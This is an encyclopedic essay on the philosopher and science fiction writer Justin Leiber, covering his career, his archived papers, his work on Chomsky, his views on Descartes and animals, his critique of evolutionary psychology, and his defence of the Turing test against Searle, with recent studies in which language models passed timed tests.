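# Justin Leiber: philosopher of mind and science fiction writer

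## Education and teaching posts

Justin Leiber (8 July 1938 – 22 March 2016) was an American philosopher of mind and language who also published five novels. Philosophers read him chiefly for his work on Noam Chomsky's linguistics and on Alan Turing, and for a short dialogue about whether animals and machines can be persons. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Leiber, Justin*, he also used his fiction to speculate about the philosophy of mind.

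Leiber, the son of the fantasy writer Fritz Leiber, grew up in Chicago and studied philosophy at the University of Chicago, where he earned a bachelor's degree (A.B.) in 1958, a master's (A.M.) in 1960 and a Ph.D. in 1967. He began teaching before he finished the doctorate, first as an instructor at Memphis State University in 1962–1963, then as an assistant professor at Utica College, which was then part of Syracuse University, from 1963 to 1965. He was also an assistant professor at the State University of New York at Buffalo from 1966 to 1968. The timeline in New York State Literary Tree's *Justin Leiber* gives the same dates for Utica and Buffalo and lists no post for the year between them.

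Leiber was then an assistant professor at Lehman College, the Bronx campus of the City University of New York, from 1968 to 1977. During that time he was an honorary visitor at King's College London in 1970–1971 and a philosophy tutor at St Catherine's College, Oxford, the following year. He took the Oxford B.Phil. in 1972.

Leiber's Oxford B.Phil., or Bachelor of Philosophy, is a graduate degree despite its name. It normally takes two years and is for students who already have a first degree in the subject. For much of the twentieth century it was the usual training for people who meant to teach philosophy in British universities. Leiber took it five years after his Chicago Ph.D., but *Justin Leiber (1938-2016)*, the obituary in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, calls it a bachelor's degree and lists it before the doctorate. According to BenBella Books' *Justin Leiber*, an author's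 note that reads as though he wrote it himself, he came first out of twenty-odd candidates in an examination where a bare pass meant work equal to an undergraduate first in Greats, Oxford's course in classics and philosophy.

Leiber returned to Oxford many times as a visiting fellow at Linacre College, a graduate-only college, for the summer (Trinity) term.

From 1976 to 1978 Leiber was a visiting scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Chomsky taught, and he began his first novel there. He then became a full professor of philosophy at the University of Houston. It is hard to establish what he taught at Houston because neither the obituaries nor the university's guide to his papers lists any courses. File 770's *Justin Leiber (1938-2016)*, an obituary on a science fiction news site, places his work mainly in the philosophy of language, then in the philosophy of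 psychology and cognitive science, but this describes his research better than his teaching.

The only classroom story that survives comes from a panel at the 1988 World Science Fiction Convention in New Orleans, where Leiber talked at length about teaching a writing course at a college with a creative writing programme. According to Evelyn Leeper's report of the panel, being a successful novelist there was bad enough, but being a successful science fiction novelist made him "a total pariah". Leeper did not name the college. Houston is the obvious guess, because Leiber had been there for ten years by then.

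Leiber seems to have moved from Houston to Florida State University in Tallahassee between 2005 and 2007, when he was in his late sixties. The obituaries do not date this move either. *In Memoriam*, the notice on the well-known philosophy blog Leiter Reports, says he taught for many years at Houston and was professor emeritus at Florida State when he died. The BenBella note still places him at Houston and names as his "daemon" Shasta IV, a cougar that lived at the university. Daemons are the animal companions in Philip Pullman's novels, and Leiber probably wrote the note for *Navigating The Golden Compass*, a book of essays on Pullman to which he contributed. LibraryThing's *Justin Leiber (1938–2016)* dates that book to 2005, and Florida State had a faculty page for him by 2007.

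### The books and their dates

Eight of Leiber's ten books came out while he was at Houston.

| Years | Post | Books |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1968 | Memphis State, Utica College, Buffalo | None |
| 1968–1977 | Lehman College | *Noam Chomsky: A Philosophic Overview* (1975) |
| 1976–1978 | MIT (visiting scientist) | *Structuralism: Skepticism and Mind in the Psychological Sciences* (1978) |
| 1978–about 2006 | University of Houston | Novels: *Beyond Rejection* (1980), *The Sword and the Eye* (1985), *The Sword and the Tower* (1986), *Beyond Humanity* (1987), *Beyond Gravity* (1988). Philosophy: *Can Animals and Machines Be Persons?* (1985), *An Invitation to Cognitive Science* (1991), *Paradoxes* (1993) |
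| From about 2006 | Florida State University | None |

Reference works disagree about some of these years, and the table uses the dates of the first editions. BenBella Books and New York State Literary Tree date Leiber's dialogue *Can Animals and Machines Be Persons?* to 1986, but two booksellers date the Hackett hardback to 1985, though one gives March and the other December. SF Encyclopedia dates the two fantasy novels to 1984 and 1985, each a year too early. The printing notice in *The Sword and the Eye* reads "First TOR Printing: May 1985", a month that the Locus index of new books confirms, and the notice in *The Sword and the Tower* reads January 1986. Some lists give Twayne as the publisher of the first two philosophy books and others give G. K. Hall. Both are right, because Twayne was then a division of G. K. Hall.

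*Paradoxes*, the last book Leiber published, is a 96-page guide for non-specialists that appeared in May 1993. It has one chapter each on the liar (who says "I am lying", and so tells the truth only if the statement is false), the dreamer and the gambler, and ends with a few pages on other paradoxes. Afterwards he wrote articles, many of them about Turing or against evolutionary psychology, the attempt to explain human thought and behaviour as adaptations produced by natural selection.

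### The papers at Houston

The University of Houston keeps Leiber's papers in its library's special collections, where they are open to researchers. Fox (1997) measured the small archive at two linear feet in the library's guide, *Justin Leiber Papers*. Most of it is typescripts of four of his novels (the two fantasies, plus *Beyond Humanity* and *Beyond Gravity*) and of "Tit for Tat", a short story that the magazine *Amazing* printed in 1987. The rest includes letters from friends and colleagues.

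Fox dated the whole collection 1970–1981, which is odd because none of those four novels appeared before 1985. Leiber may have drafted all of them years before publication, but the dates more likely come from the letters. The folder list in University of Houston Libraries' *Box 4* includes a letter from December 1981 and gives the same 1970–1981 span for undated items such as the blurb for *Beyond Rejection*. The guide is therefore not good evidence of when he wrote the fiction.

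The letters matter more for his philosophy. The list has nine dated entries for letters from Chomsky to Leiber, from 9 October 1972 to 26 January 1976. Three are from 1973 and three from 1974, when Leiber was presumably writing his book on Chomsky, which came out in 1975. The list does not summarise the letters, so it is unclear how far Chomsky corrected or approved of Leiber's work. The two were in touch for years before Leiber went to MIT, and the letters stop in the year he arrived, when he could have talked to Chomsky in person.

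His other correspondents, from both sides of the Atlantic, worked in philosophy, linguistics and fiction. John Robert Ross, an MIT linguist and former student of Chomsky who had become one of his opponents, wrote to Leiber in January 1972. The philosopher of science Rom Harré, a fellow of Linacre College, wrote twice in one week of November 1973. The University of Houston Libraries also have letters from the Oxford philosopher Stuart Hampshire (spelled "Hempshire" in the list) and one from David Wiggins, who worked on what makes a thing or a person the same over time. The novelist Robert Bloch, known for *Psycho*, wrote in January 1980, the year of Leiber's first novel. Near the end of the box is an item titled "Field Manual for Close Encounters with E.T.I." (extraterrestrial intelligence), in the folder next to "Questions on Consciousness and Narrative Structure".

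### Cognitive science in the 1970s

Leiber reached MIT just as cognitive science was becoming an organised field. It is the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy and neuroscience. For decades before it, many American psychologists had been behaviourists, who studied how animals and people responded to stimuli and thought talk of inner mental processes had no place in a science. That position weakened from the late 1950s. Chomsky argued that nobody could explain how people speak without describing the rules they carry in their heads, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a computer program that proved theorems in logic, which made inner processing look like something an engineer could study. In the mid-1970s the Sloan Foundation, an American charity, began to fund joint research across these disciplines, and the journal *Cognitive Science*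 started in 1977. Neuroscience had a smaller role at this stage, because many in the field thought they could work out the mind's program without first knowing how the brain worked.

The idea of a program for the mind goes back to a 1936 paper by Turing. A Turing machine is an abstract model of a device that follows a fixed set of simple rules. It has a tape as long as it needs, divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a fixed list. A head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and its rules all have the same form: in state q, on reading symbol s, write symbol s′, move one square left or right, and go into state q′.

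Take a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes. It starts in state A at the leftmost stroke, and it needs only two rules:

- In state A, on a stroke: leave the stroke, move one square right, stay in state A.
- In state A, on a blank: write a stroke and stop.

Given three strokes, the machine passes over them one by one, reaches the blank, writes a fourth stroke and halts. It has gone from three to four without any understanding of numbers. Turing argued that some machine of this kind can do any calculation that a person could do by rote with pencil and paper. He also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. Given the right instructions, this one machine can do the work of all the others, roughly as a modern computer does with its software.

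The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of computation carried out by the brain. Hilary Putnam developed a version of it in the 1960s, and Jerry Fodor, who taught at MIT, defended it at book length in *The Language of Thought* in 1975. On Fodor's version, a belief is a string of symbols in the brain, and reasoning turns some strings into others by their shape alone. Suppose the brain holds one string for "if it rains, the match is off" and another for "it rains". A rule that matches the second string to the first half of the first can produce "the match is off" without using the meaning of either string, and the result is still a sensible thing to believe. The theory was attractive mainly because it explained how a physical object could reason.

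If a mind is to a brain as a program is to a computer, then the same mind could in principle run on something other than the brain it started in, an idea that recurs throughout Leiber's fiction. Turing's 1936 result showed what people can calculate by following rules on paper. It does not prove the theory, because whether the brain itself works by following rules is a further question, which Leiber discussed at length.

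Nativism is the view that much of what a mind knows or can do, above all language, is inborn and not learned. Empiricists hold that nearly all of it comes from experience. Chomsky argued for nativism by pointing out that small children hear a limited and messy sample of speech, and few adults teach them any grammar, yet within a few years they can produce and understand sentences they have never heard. He concluded that a good part of the grammar must be inborn. An empiricist can answer that he underrated how much a child can learn from ordinary talk, and the two sides were still arguing about this long after Leiber's first book.

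Nativism and the computational theory are separate claims, though many of the people Leiber met at MIT believed both. An empiricist could accept the computational theory, since a computer might start out almost empty and learn nearly everything from examples. Nativists can also reject the theory. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes thought that people are born with certain ideas, but also that no machine could ever use language as people do. Chomsky still claimed him as an intellectual ancestor, and in 1988 Leiber published a long article titled "'Cartesian' Linguistics?"

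## Language, Descartes and evolution

### The books on Chomsky and structuralism

Leiber's first book, *Noam Chomsky* (1975), came out of lectures he gave at Lehman College in the spring of 1973. It is an introduction for non-specialists, though he spent much of it on what Chomsky's work means for psychology, philosophy and politics. Leiber was struck that Chomsky wanted to break down the professional borders between these subjects and linguistics.

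The linguistics in question is generative grammar. A generative grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that produces every sentence of a language, gives each one a structure, and produces nothing that is not a sentence. Four rules are enough for a tiny piece of English:

- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A noun phrase is "the" and a noun, with or without a relative clause after it.
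- A relative clause is "that" followed by a verb phrase.
- A verb phrase is "is" and an adjective, or "chased" and a noun phrase.

The rules produce "The dog is hungry" and "The dog that is noisy is hungry". A noun phrase can contain a relative clause that contains another noun phrase, so the rules also produce "The dog that chased the cat that is noisy is hungry" and longer sentences without limit.

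A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could guess that English speakers form questions by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Both guesses fit every simple sentence, but they give different questions for "The dog that is noisy is hungry". The first gives "Is the dog that noisy is hungry?" and the second gives the correct "Is the dog that is noisy hungry?" Chomsky argued that children may hear almost no questions of this longer kind and still get them right, so they must start out expecting rules to depend on the structure of a sentence rather than on the order of its words.

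Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this in 1987 by prompting children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made many mistakes but never the one that the first guess predicts. That supports Chomsky's claim about what children know but does not settle how they came to know it. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied that questions of the longer kind are much more common in ordinary English than Chomsky had assumed.

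If Chomsky is right, recording what people say is a poor way to study the mind. An essay in The New York Review of Books explained his view by comparing language to an iceberg, with actual speech at the top and the speaker's knowledge of the language underneath. According to the 1976 notice of Leiber's *Noam Chomsky* in the *Review of Metaphysics*, he used Chomsky's linguistics to point out defects in Anglo-American analytical philosophy. He also thought most criticism of Chomsky was misguided because the critics separated the general claims about mind from the technical results, when they needed to understand the grammar before judging the philosophy.

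This is a reasonable demand on a critic, but it has limits. Chomsky replaced his technical proposals several times over the following decades but kept his nativism throughout. If his general claims survived that much change in the details, they can't depend on those details as closely as Leiber suggested.

Leiber was still making the same complaint a quarter of a century later. In *Language without linguistics* (1999) he answered a critic named Lin, who had set out to defend the common-sense view of language against Chomsky's. Leiber argued that Lin was really attacking views that nearly all linguists and developmental psychologists share. He added that the philosophers Lin had cited in support (W. V. O. Quine, Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin) all disagreed sharply with Lin.

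Leiber's second book, *Structuralism* (1978), is much less discussed, and reviews of it are hard to find. Structuralists explain a thing by its place in a system of relations, as the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure did with words and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss with myths. Judging by the subtitle, *Skepticism and Mind in the Psychological Sciences*, Leiber extended the discussion from linguistics to psychology as a whole and asked how far a science of the mind can answer the sceptic.

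### Descartes on speech and on animals

In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), Chomsky presented his nativism as part of a long tradition. He drew on a passage in which Descartes imagines a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. Descartes thought such a machine quite possible, but found it inconceivable that it should arrange words so as to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Chomsky saw this as an early statement of what he considered the central fact about language, that ordinary speakers keep producing new sentences that fit the occasion.

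Leiber took up the claim in *'Cartesian' Linguistics?* (1988), a 38-page article in the journal *Philosophia* that was later reprinted in the collection *The Chomskyan Turn* alongside two chapters by Chomsky. The quotation marks and question mark in his title suit a claim that calls for some caution. Descartes and Chomsky both made the observation about speech and believed that people are born with a good deal of what they know. But Descartes concluded that people must have an immaterial soul, while Chomsky treats language as part of human biology. Descartes also wrote no grammar. Chomsky took the grammatical ideas from later works, above all the Port-Royal grammar of 1660, and historians dispute how much that grammar owed to Descartes. Chomsky's defenders answer that he used "Cartesian" for anyone who shared the insight about speech, including people who disagreed with Descartes on other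 matters. The claim holds in that loose sense but is much weaker as a history of who influenced whom.

The same passage also discusses animals. They don't answer whatever people say to them, so Descartes saw no need to suppose that they have souls, and he called them machines. Many writers have concluded that he thought a whimpering dog felt nothing. They often repeat a seventeenth-century witness's story that followers of Descartes beat dogs with indifference and nailed live animals to boards to cut them open.

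Leiber defended Descartes on both counts. Peter Singer, Mary Midgley and other modern writers took the story from a 1941 book by the historian Leonora Rosenfield. Leiber objected that they left out Rosenfield's own view that pious opponents of Descartes had made it up. He also denied that Descartes ever believed animals cannot feel pain.

Others shared Leiber's view on the second point. In *A Brute to the Brutes?* (1978), Cottingham argued that Descartes called animals automata and denied them thought and self-consciousness, but that none of this commits him to saying they do not feel. Harrison added circumstantial evidence in *Descartes on Animals* (1992). Nearly everyone in the seventeenth century who held the supposedly Cartesian view that animals feel no pain defended it by arguing that it cleared God of blame for their undeserved suffering, but Descartes never used this argument.

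Other scholars still read Descartes the traditional way. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, took the doctrine to deny animals far more than reason, and *Descartes' nameless bitch*, a paper on vivisection in the period, concludes that his texts rule out animal pain. Much depends on a 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More, in which Descartes granted animals sensation only so far as it depends on a bodily organ and said that human sensation includes thought. On this account, a dog with a broken paw would have the nerve signal and would whimper, but the letter leaves open whether it would feel pain in the sense people usually care about. Leiber therefore had a stronger case for denying that Descartes licensed cruelty than for denying that he doubted animal pain.

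Moral philosophers usually assume that what people owe to animals depends on a capacity they share, such as consciousness. In *On Responsible Knowledge Making and the Moral Standing of Animals*, McLean (2007) read Leiber as departing from this assumption. On this reading, neither Leiber nor Descartes thought animals were conscious, yet both thought them worthy of moral consideration. The position is unusual but coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that arguments against animal consciousness tend to serve as excuses for how people treat animals, but also that some philosophers do not make moral consideration depend on consciousness.

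The moral half of McLean's reading fits Leiber's defence of Descartes well, but the other half, about animal consciousness, probably overstates his view. In 1988 Leiber was among the philosophers who challenged Thomas Nagel's claim that humans could never grasp what it is like to be a bat, which suggests that he thought animal minds could be investigated. A character in his 1985 dialogue also argues at length that a chimpanzee is a person. Neither is conclusive, since the character may not speak for Leiber, and someone can study bats and conclude that they are not conscious. Still, it seems safer to say that Leiber doubted animal consciousness than that he denied it outright.

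### Form without purpose

Chomsky was skeptical that natural selection, the obvious explanation, accounts for any grammar that children are born with. Leiber went further and, in papers from 2001 to 2008, attacked the use of evolutionary explanation in psychology altogether.

The first of them concerns an apparent conflict in Turing's work. In 1950 Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the experimenter's changes to the machine with genetic mutations, and hoped the experimenter could work faster than natural selection. Two years later, in a paper on how embryos take shape, he used only physical and chemical causes, without appealing to purpose or function.

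Turing's small worked example from 1952 shows what he had in mind. Two neighbouring cells each contain two chemicals, X and Y. In each cell X changes at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so nothing changes when both equal 1. A cell on its own returns to that balance after any small disturbance. Now let the chemicals leak between the cells, X slowly (0.5 times the difference) and Y quickly (4.5 times the difference), and suppose that chance has left a slight imbalance:

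| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Y | 1.02 | 0.98 |

In the first cell, the reactions add X at a rate of 0.18 and leakage removes it at 0.06, a net gain of 0.12. The reactions add Y at 0.22 and leakage removes it at 0.18, a net gain of 0.04. The first cell already had more of both chemicals, and the second cell loses them at the same rates as the first gains them, so two nearly identical cells become steadily more different. In a sheet of many cells, the same process can produce spots or stripes, which can be explained this way without reference to their purpose.

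Leiber took this to be Turing's model of real biological explanation. He argued that an evolutionary account of a trait is instead a story about the past, told in the vocabulary of aims and purposes that people use for human history. Such a story may suggest good hypotheses, but Leiber did not count it as physical science. On this view, psychologists who build on evolutionary biology have not grounded their subject in natural science, because the part of biology they build on isn't natural science. In a companion paper, *Philosophy, engineering, biology, and history*, Leiber pointed to Turing's comparison of "mother nature" to an earnest AI researcher. The researcher may send different child machines to school in the hope that one will eventually pass, but knows that the course of the experiment is history and accident.

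The evolutionists' best answer is that Turing and Darwin were explaining different things. Turing's equations show how a leopard embryo could form spots, but not why the leopards alive today carry genes for that chemistry. To explain that, a biologist has to look at which ancestors left offspring. Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, made a similar reply to Jerry Fodor, who had also called evolutionary explanation after-the-fact narrative. Survival and reproduction, Harnad argued, sort inherited variations with no mind involved, and biologists can investigate which traits helped and how. He suspected Fodor of stretching Chomsky's argument about the child's limited evidence well beyond language. Much of geology is history too, and few people would exclude it from natural science for that. So Leiber's argument seems to me too quick, though it does count against anyone who thinks a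 plausible story about the Stone Age is as good as a mechanism.

### Incest avoidance and the trouble with "selected for"

Leiber's 2006 paper disputed what many evolutionary psychologists regard as their best case, the claim that people have an instinct against incest. Its title says that this "paradigm case" for evolutionary psychology "evaporates". The Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck proposed the instinct in 1891. Inbreeding harms offspring, so ancestors who avoided it left more descendants. An instinct cannot detect kinship directly, so Westermarck thought it worked by making people lose sexual interest in anyone they had lived closely with as small children.

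The classic evidence comes from unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim and in Taiwan. Kibbutz children lived in groups with others their age. Joseph Shepher's abstract, which Benoit (2008) quoted on a mailing list, reports 2,769 marriages among the second generation and none within a peer group. In Taiwan, some families adopted a small girl and raised her to marry their son. Boise State University's *Incest Avoidance* reports that, for 1900–1925, about a fifth of these marriages ended in divorce, the bride committed adultery in another fifth, and the couples averaged less than one child over five years.

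Both sets of figures have other possible explanations. Kibbutz women tended to marry somewhat older men, which ruled out most of their own group, and military service introduced everyone to many new people just as they reached marrying age. Shor (2012) pointed out that Shepher counted only marriages in the larger population, and that people who do not marry may still be attracted to each other. In Taiwan, a girl had plenty of other reasons to be unhappy, since her parents had given her away and her foster parents then chose her husband. *Beyond Westermarck*, though published in the journal *Evolutionary Psychology*, includes the objection that childhood closeness may explain avoidance between siblings but cannot explain other forms of incest avoidance.

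The evolutionary psychologists' best reply rests on newer evidence from ordinary families. *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) found that the longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, the more strongly they condemned sibling incest. After controlling for this, people's beliefs about whether they were genetically related to the sibling made no difference. If the aversion came only from a rule about relatives, those beliefs should have mattered. Later work, described in Scientific American's *Evolving a Mechanism to Avoid Sex with Siblings*, found a second cue. People who had seen a younger sibling as a newborn felt a strong aversion however long the two had lived together, while for other siblings the aversion depended on the time spent living together.

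Chris Fraley and Michael Marks got contrary results. According to The Psychologist, they falsely told some students that strangers' faces had been altered to resemble the students' own, and those students found the faces less attractive. That looks more like the effect of a taboo, as Freud had thought. Lieberman and colleagues published a reply, which *Incest and Humor* discusses. Their proposed system uses years of living together as its input, which a stranger's photograph doesn't provide, so the experiment does little to weaken their main claim.

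Evolutionary psychologists also have an argument that should have appealed to Leiber. They conclude that the cues children use to recognize siblings must be inborn, because a child could learn them only by checking them against people already known to be siblings, and the child doesn't yet know who those people are. This has the same form as Chomsky's argument about grammar, so a nativist who accepts one needs a reason to reject the other. One possible reason is that parents tell children who their siblings are, but the findings on belief make it less convincing.

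The evidence since 2003 makes it likely that some aversion grows with childhood closeness, so "evaporates" was too strong. Leiber's doubts hold up better for the taboo itself. Cofnas argues that feeling an aversion differs from having a moral rule, because people who find something distasteful for themselves do not automatically forbid it to everyone else. Even if the aversion evolved, most of the rule could still come from culture.

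Leiber's 2008 paper turned from the evidence to a logical problem, which he called the indeterminacy of selection. Fodor was making a closely related argument at the time. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Every ancestor with one trait had the other, so both spread together. Biologists want to say that selection favoured hearts for pumping, but the record of who survived is the same on either description. A human breeder can intend to select one trait and ignore the other, but natural selection involves no intentions. The same problem arises with incest avoidance. For most of human history, "avoid your siblings" and "avoid the children you grew up with" picked out nearly the same people, so it is unclear which rule evolution is supposed to have built in.

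The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober gave the standard reply. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) and again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), he argued that there can be selection for one of two perfectly correlated traits without selection for the other. A toy from his earlier work illustrates the idea. It is a box of balls shaken over a sieve, in which all the small balls happen to be green and all the large ones red. Only green balls fall through, but they do so because they are small, not because they are green. "Selected for" is a claim about causes, and it doesn't require a selector with intentions. In the incest case, an evolutionary psychologist can say that avoiding siblings brought the benefit and that childhood closeness was the cue.

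Sober's reply successfully defends the theory of natural selection, but it is less help to a psychologist with a particular hypothesis. Researchers can test a sieve again with large green balls, but they cannot rerun the lives of people who died a hundred thousand years ago and whose minds left no fossils. In some cases, comparisons with other species and with unusual upbringings can replace the missing experiment, as they partly do for incest. Where they cannot, Leiber's complaint is still a good point about evidence.

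## Turing, Wittgenstein and thinking machines

Descartes thought no machine could ever respond sensibly to everything people said to it. In 1950 Turing proposed judging a machine by questioning it, which became known as the Turing test. Leiber's longest defence of the test is in *An Invitation to Cognitive Science* (1991), a history of the field that focuses mainly on Turing and Ludwig Wittgenstein. A review, also titled *An Invitation to Cognitive Science*, called the book fun and found at its centre the old question of whether people who describe the mind as a computer are looking in a mirror or forcing themselves into a mould.

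### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

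Later in the same paper, a man takes the woman's part, a change Turing did not explain. Most people have since ignored gender and asked the interrogator only to tell a machine from a human. In *Turing Test*, a survey of fifty years of debate, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman argued that the original game was fairer than it looks. The man and the machine both pretend to be something they are not, so the machine's score is compared with another impostor's.

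Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He set no pass mark, so people still score the test in different ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some people pass a machine if it convinces interrogators more often than chance, while others compare its success with a man's success at imitating a woman.

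Many philosophers have read the Turing test as a behaviourist definition of thinking, by which anything that behaves like a thinker is a thinker. Turing's own example, in which a man pretends to be a woman, counts against this reading, because a man who fools every interrogator is still not a woman. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called the example a red herring.

Leiber's explanation was that a man who passes as a woman in conversation has managed to think like one. By the same reasoning, a machine that passes as a human has managed to think like a human, so it must be able to think. In their long critical notice, *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, the philosophers Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland disagreed with much of the book but thought this explanation made better sense of Turing's paper than any earlier account. They added that it makes the test an inference from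 behaviour to the thinking behind it. Objections that apply only to behaviourism therefore do not apply to the test.

The weak step is from the man to the machine. The man already had a mind, and the only question was whether he could use it to think as someone else does, but with the machine the question is whether it has a mind at all. Critics of the test point to simple programs that seemed human to some people, such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed rules, and PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. If such programs could really pass, imitating a thinker would not require thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives a good answer, which is that fooling people who suspect nothing is much easier than surviving, over many trials, the questions of someone who knows that one of the two is a machine.

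Leiber also claimed that we have to use the same test on other people. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so each of us goes by what others say and do. Turing had made a similar point when he wrote of the "polite convention that everyone thinks". But people credit babies with minds long before the babies can hold a conversation, so conversation can't be the only reason we think others have minds. Turing avoided this problem because he never claimed that a thinker has to pass the test.

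### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle described what became the best-known argument against the test. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in more symbols which, unknown to him, are questions. The man identifies them by shape, follows the instructions and passes out symbols that correctly answer the questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's summary that the man passes the Turing test for Chinese "but he does not understand a word of Chinese". A computer also only follows instructions for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

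For Leiber, passing the Turing test meant actually and reliably passing it in real time, so a story about something that might pass in principle is not a counterexample. The pun in the title of his article on the subject, *On Turing's Turing test and why the matter matters* (Leiber, 1995), suggests his reasoning, that what a thing is made of limits how fast it can work.

Searle's man would work far too slowly for any interrogator to mistake him for a Chinese speaker. A language model with 405 billion adjustable numbers does roughly two arithmetic operations with each of them to produce one word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need more than 25,000 years to do the same.

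The condition works even better against an example by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say at any point in a conversation and looks up each reply when it is needed. The machine would seem intelligent without doing any thinking. But even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Such a machine is logically possible, but nobody will ever meet one and have to decide whether it is thinking.

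Searle can give a reply that is not available in defense of Block's machine. An electronic computer can run the same program fast enough to pass the Turing test, and Searle can ask what the computer has, apart from speed, that the man lacks. If following the instructions slowly gives no understanding, it is hard to see why following them quickly should. Leiber could say that a thousandfold difference in speed often matters in nature, but he would then need to explain how it matters here.

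A more direct answer, usually called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese, and any understanding belongs to the man, the book and the symbols together. Leiber's picture of the mind fits this answer well. *Welcome to Wales* (1995), an article on Searle, opens with a passage in which Leiber compared the computations behind sight and language to the flow of blood through the brain's vessels, which nobody can observe in themselves. If most understanding happens outside awareness, the man's sense that he understands nothing proves less than Searle supposed. Searle answered the systems reply by arguing that the man could memorise the whole book and still not know what the symbols meant.

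So the real-time condition saves the test as evidence about machines that people actually meet, but it doesn't refute Searle's claim that a program alone is never enough.

### A timed test that language models passed

When Leiber wrote, no machine came close to passing. That has changed. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each interrogator chat for five minutes with a person and a computer system at the same time, then choose which one was human. They ran the experiment once with undergraduates and once with people recruited online, nearly 500 participants in all. Some of the models received a "persona" prompt, instructions to play a particular kind of person with a particular way of writing. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives these results:

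| System | Persona prompt | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With the prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real human. Without it, they were right 64 per cent of the time, which still fits Turing's prediction that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time.

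These models passed in fact and in real time, so the remaining requirement is reliability. Five minutes is a short conversation, but the researchers also ran a 15-minute version, and UC San Diego reports that models passed as human there too. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant misidentified the machine. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, so short limits may have helped the models in other studies. But Temtsin tested GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges did no better than chance at identifying a language model. Of their 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

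The persona prompt is a more interesting problem for Leiber's argument. His man's success at passing as a woman is a sign of thought because he works out for himself how to do it, whereas GPT-4.5 needed people to tell it what sort of character to play. Bergen thought the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that would take. But an actor who follows a director's notes still has to think, so the prompt only weakens the inference from success to thought.

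Philosophers do not agree that the matter is settled. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguished people who accept that language models have passed the Turing test and infer that they think, people who accept the pass but deny the intelligence, and people who deny the pass. Leiber's condition mainly helps with the dispute over whether the models have passed, because it specifies what should count as a pass. The dispute over whether passing shows intelligence is the same one he had with Searle.

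### Is the mind a Turing machine?

Leiber also thought that we can learn something about the mind directly from Turing's mathematics. The Church-Turing thesis, named partly after the American logician Alonzo Church, is Turing's 1936 claim that his machines can do any rote calculation. Leiber inferred from it that some Turing machine must represent the workings of your mind, and that in principle you are that machine.

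Proudfoot and Copeland objected that this leaves out a premise. The thesis covers only calculations that follow a fixed recipe, so Leiber also needed to show that a recipe can calculate what a brain does. They thought Searle and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made the same mistake.

The premise isn't trivial, because Turing proved in the same 1936 paper that some things are beyond every Turing machine. His proof uses a diagonal argument. Some Turing machines print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Put all of these machines in a list and write out what each one prints. The list might begin like this:

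| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Machine 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Machine 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Machine 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Changing each digit on the diagonal, 0110…, gives 1001… The new sequence differs from machine 1's in the first digit, from machine 2's in the second, and so on down the list. No machine on the list prints it, and the list includes every machine that prints an endless sequence.

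Leiber limited his claim to minds that are "determinate structures", but the example shows that this doesn't help, because every digit of the new sequence is determinate and yet no Turing machine can produce the sequence.

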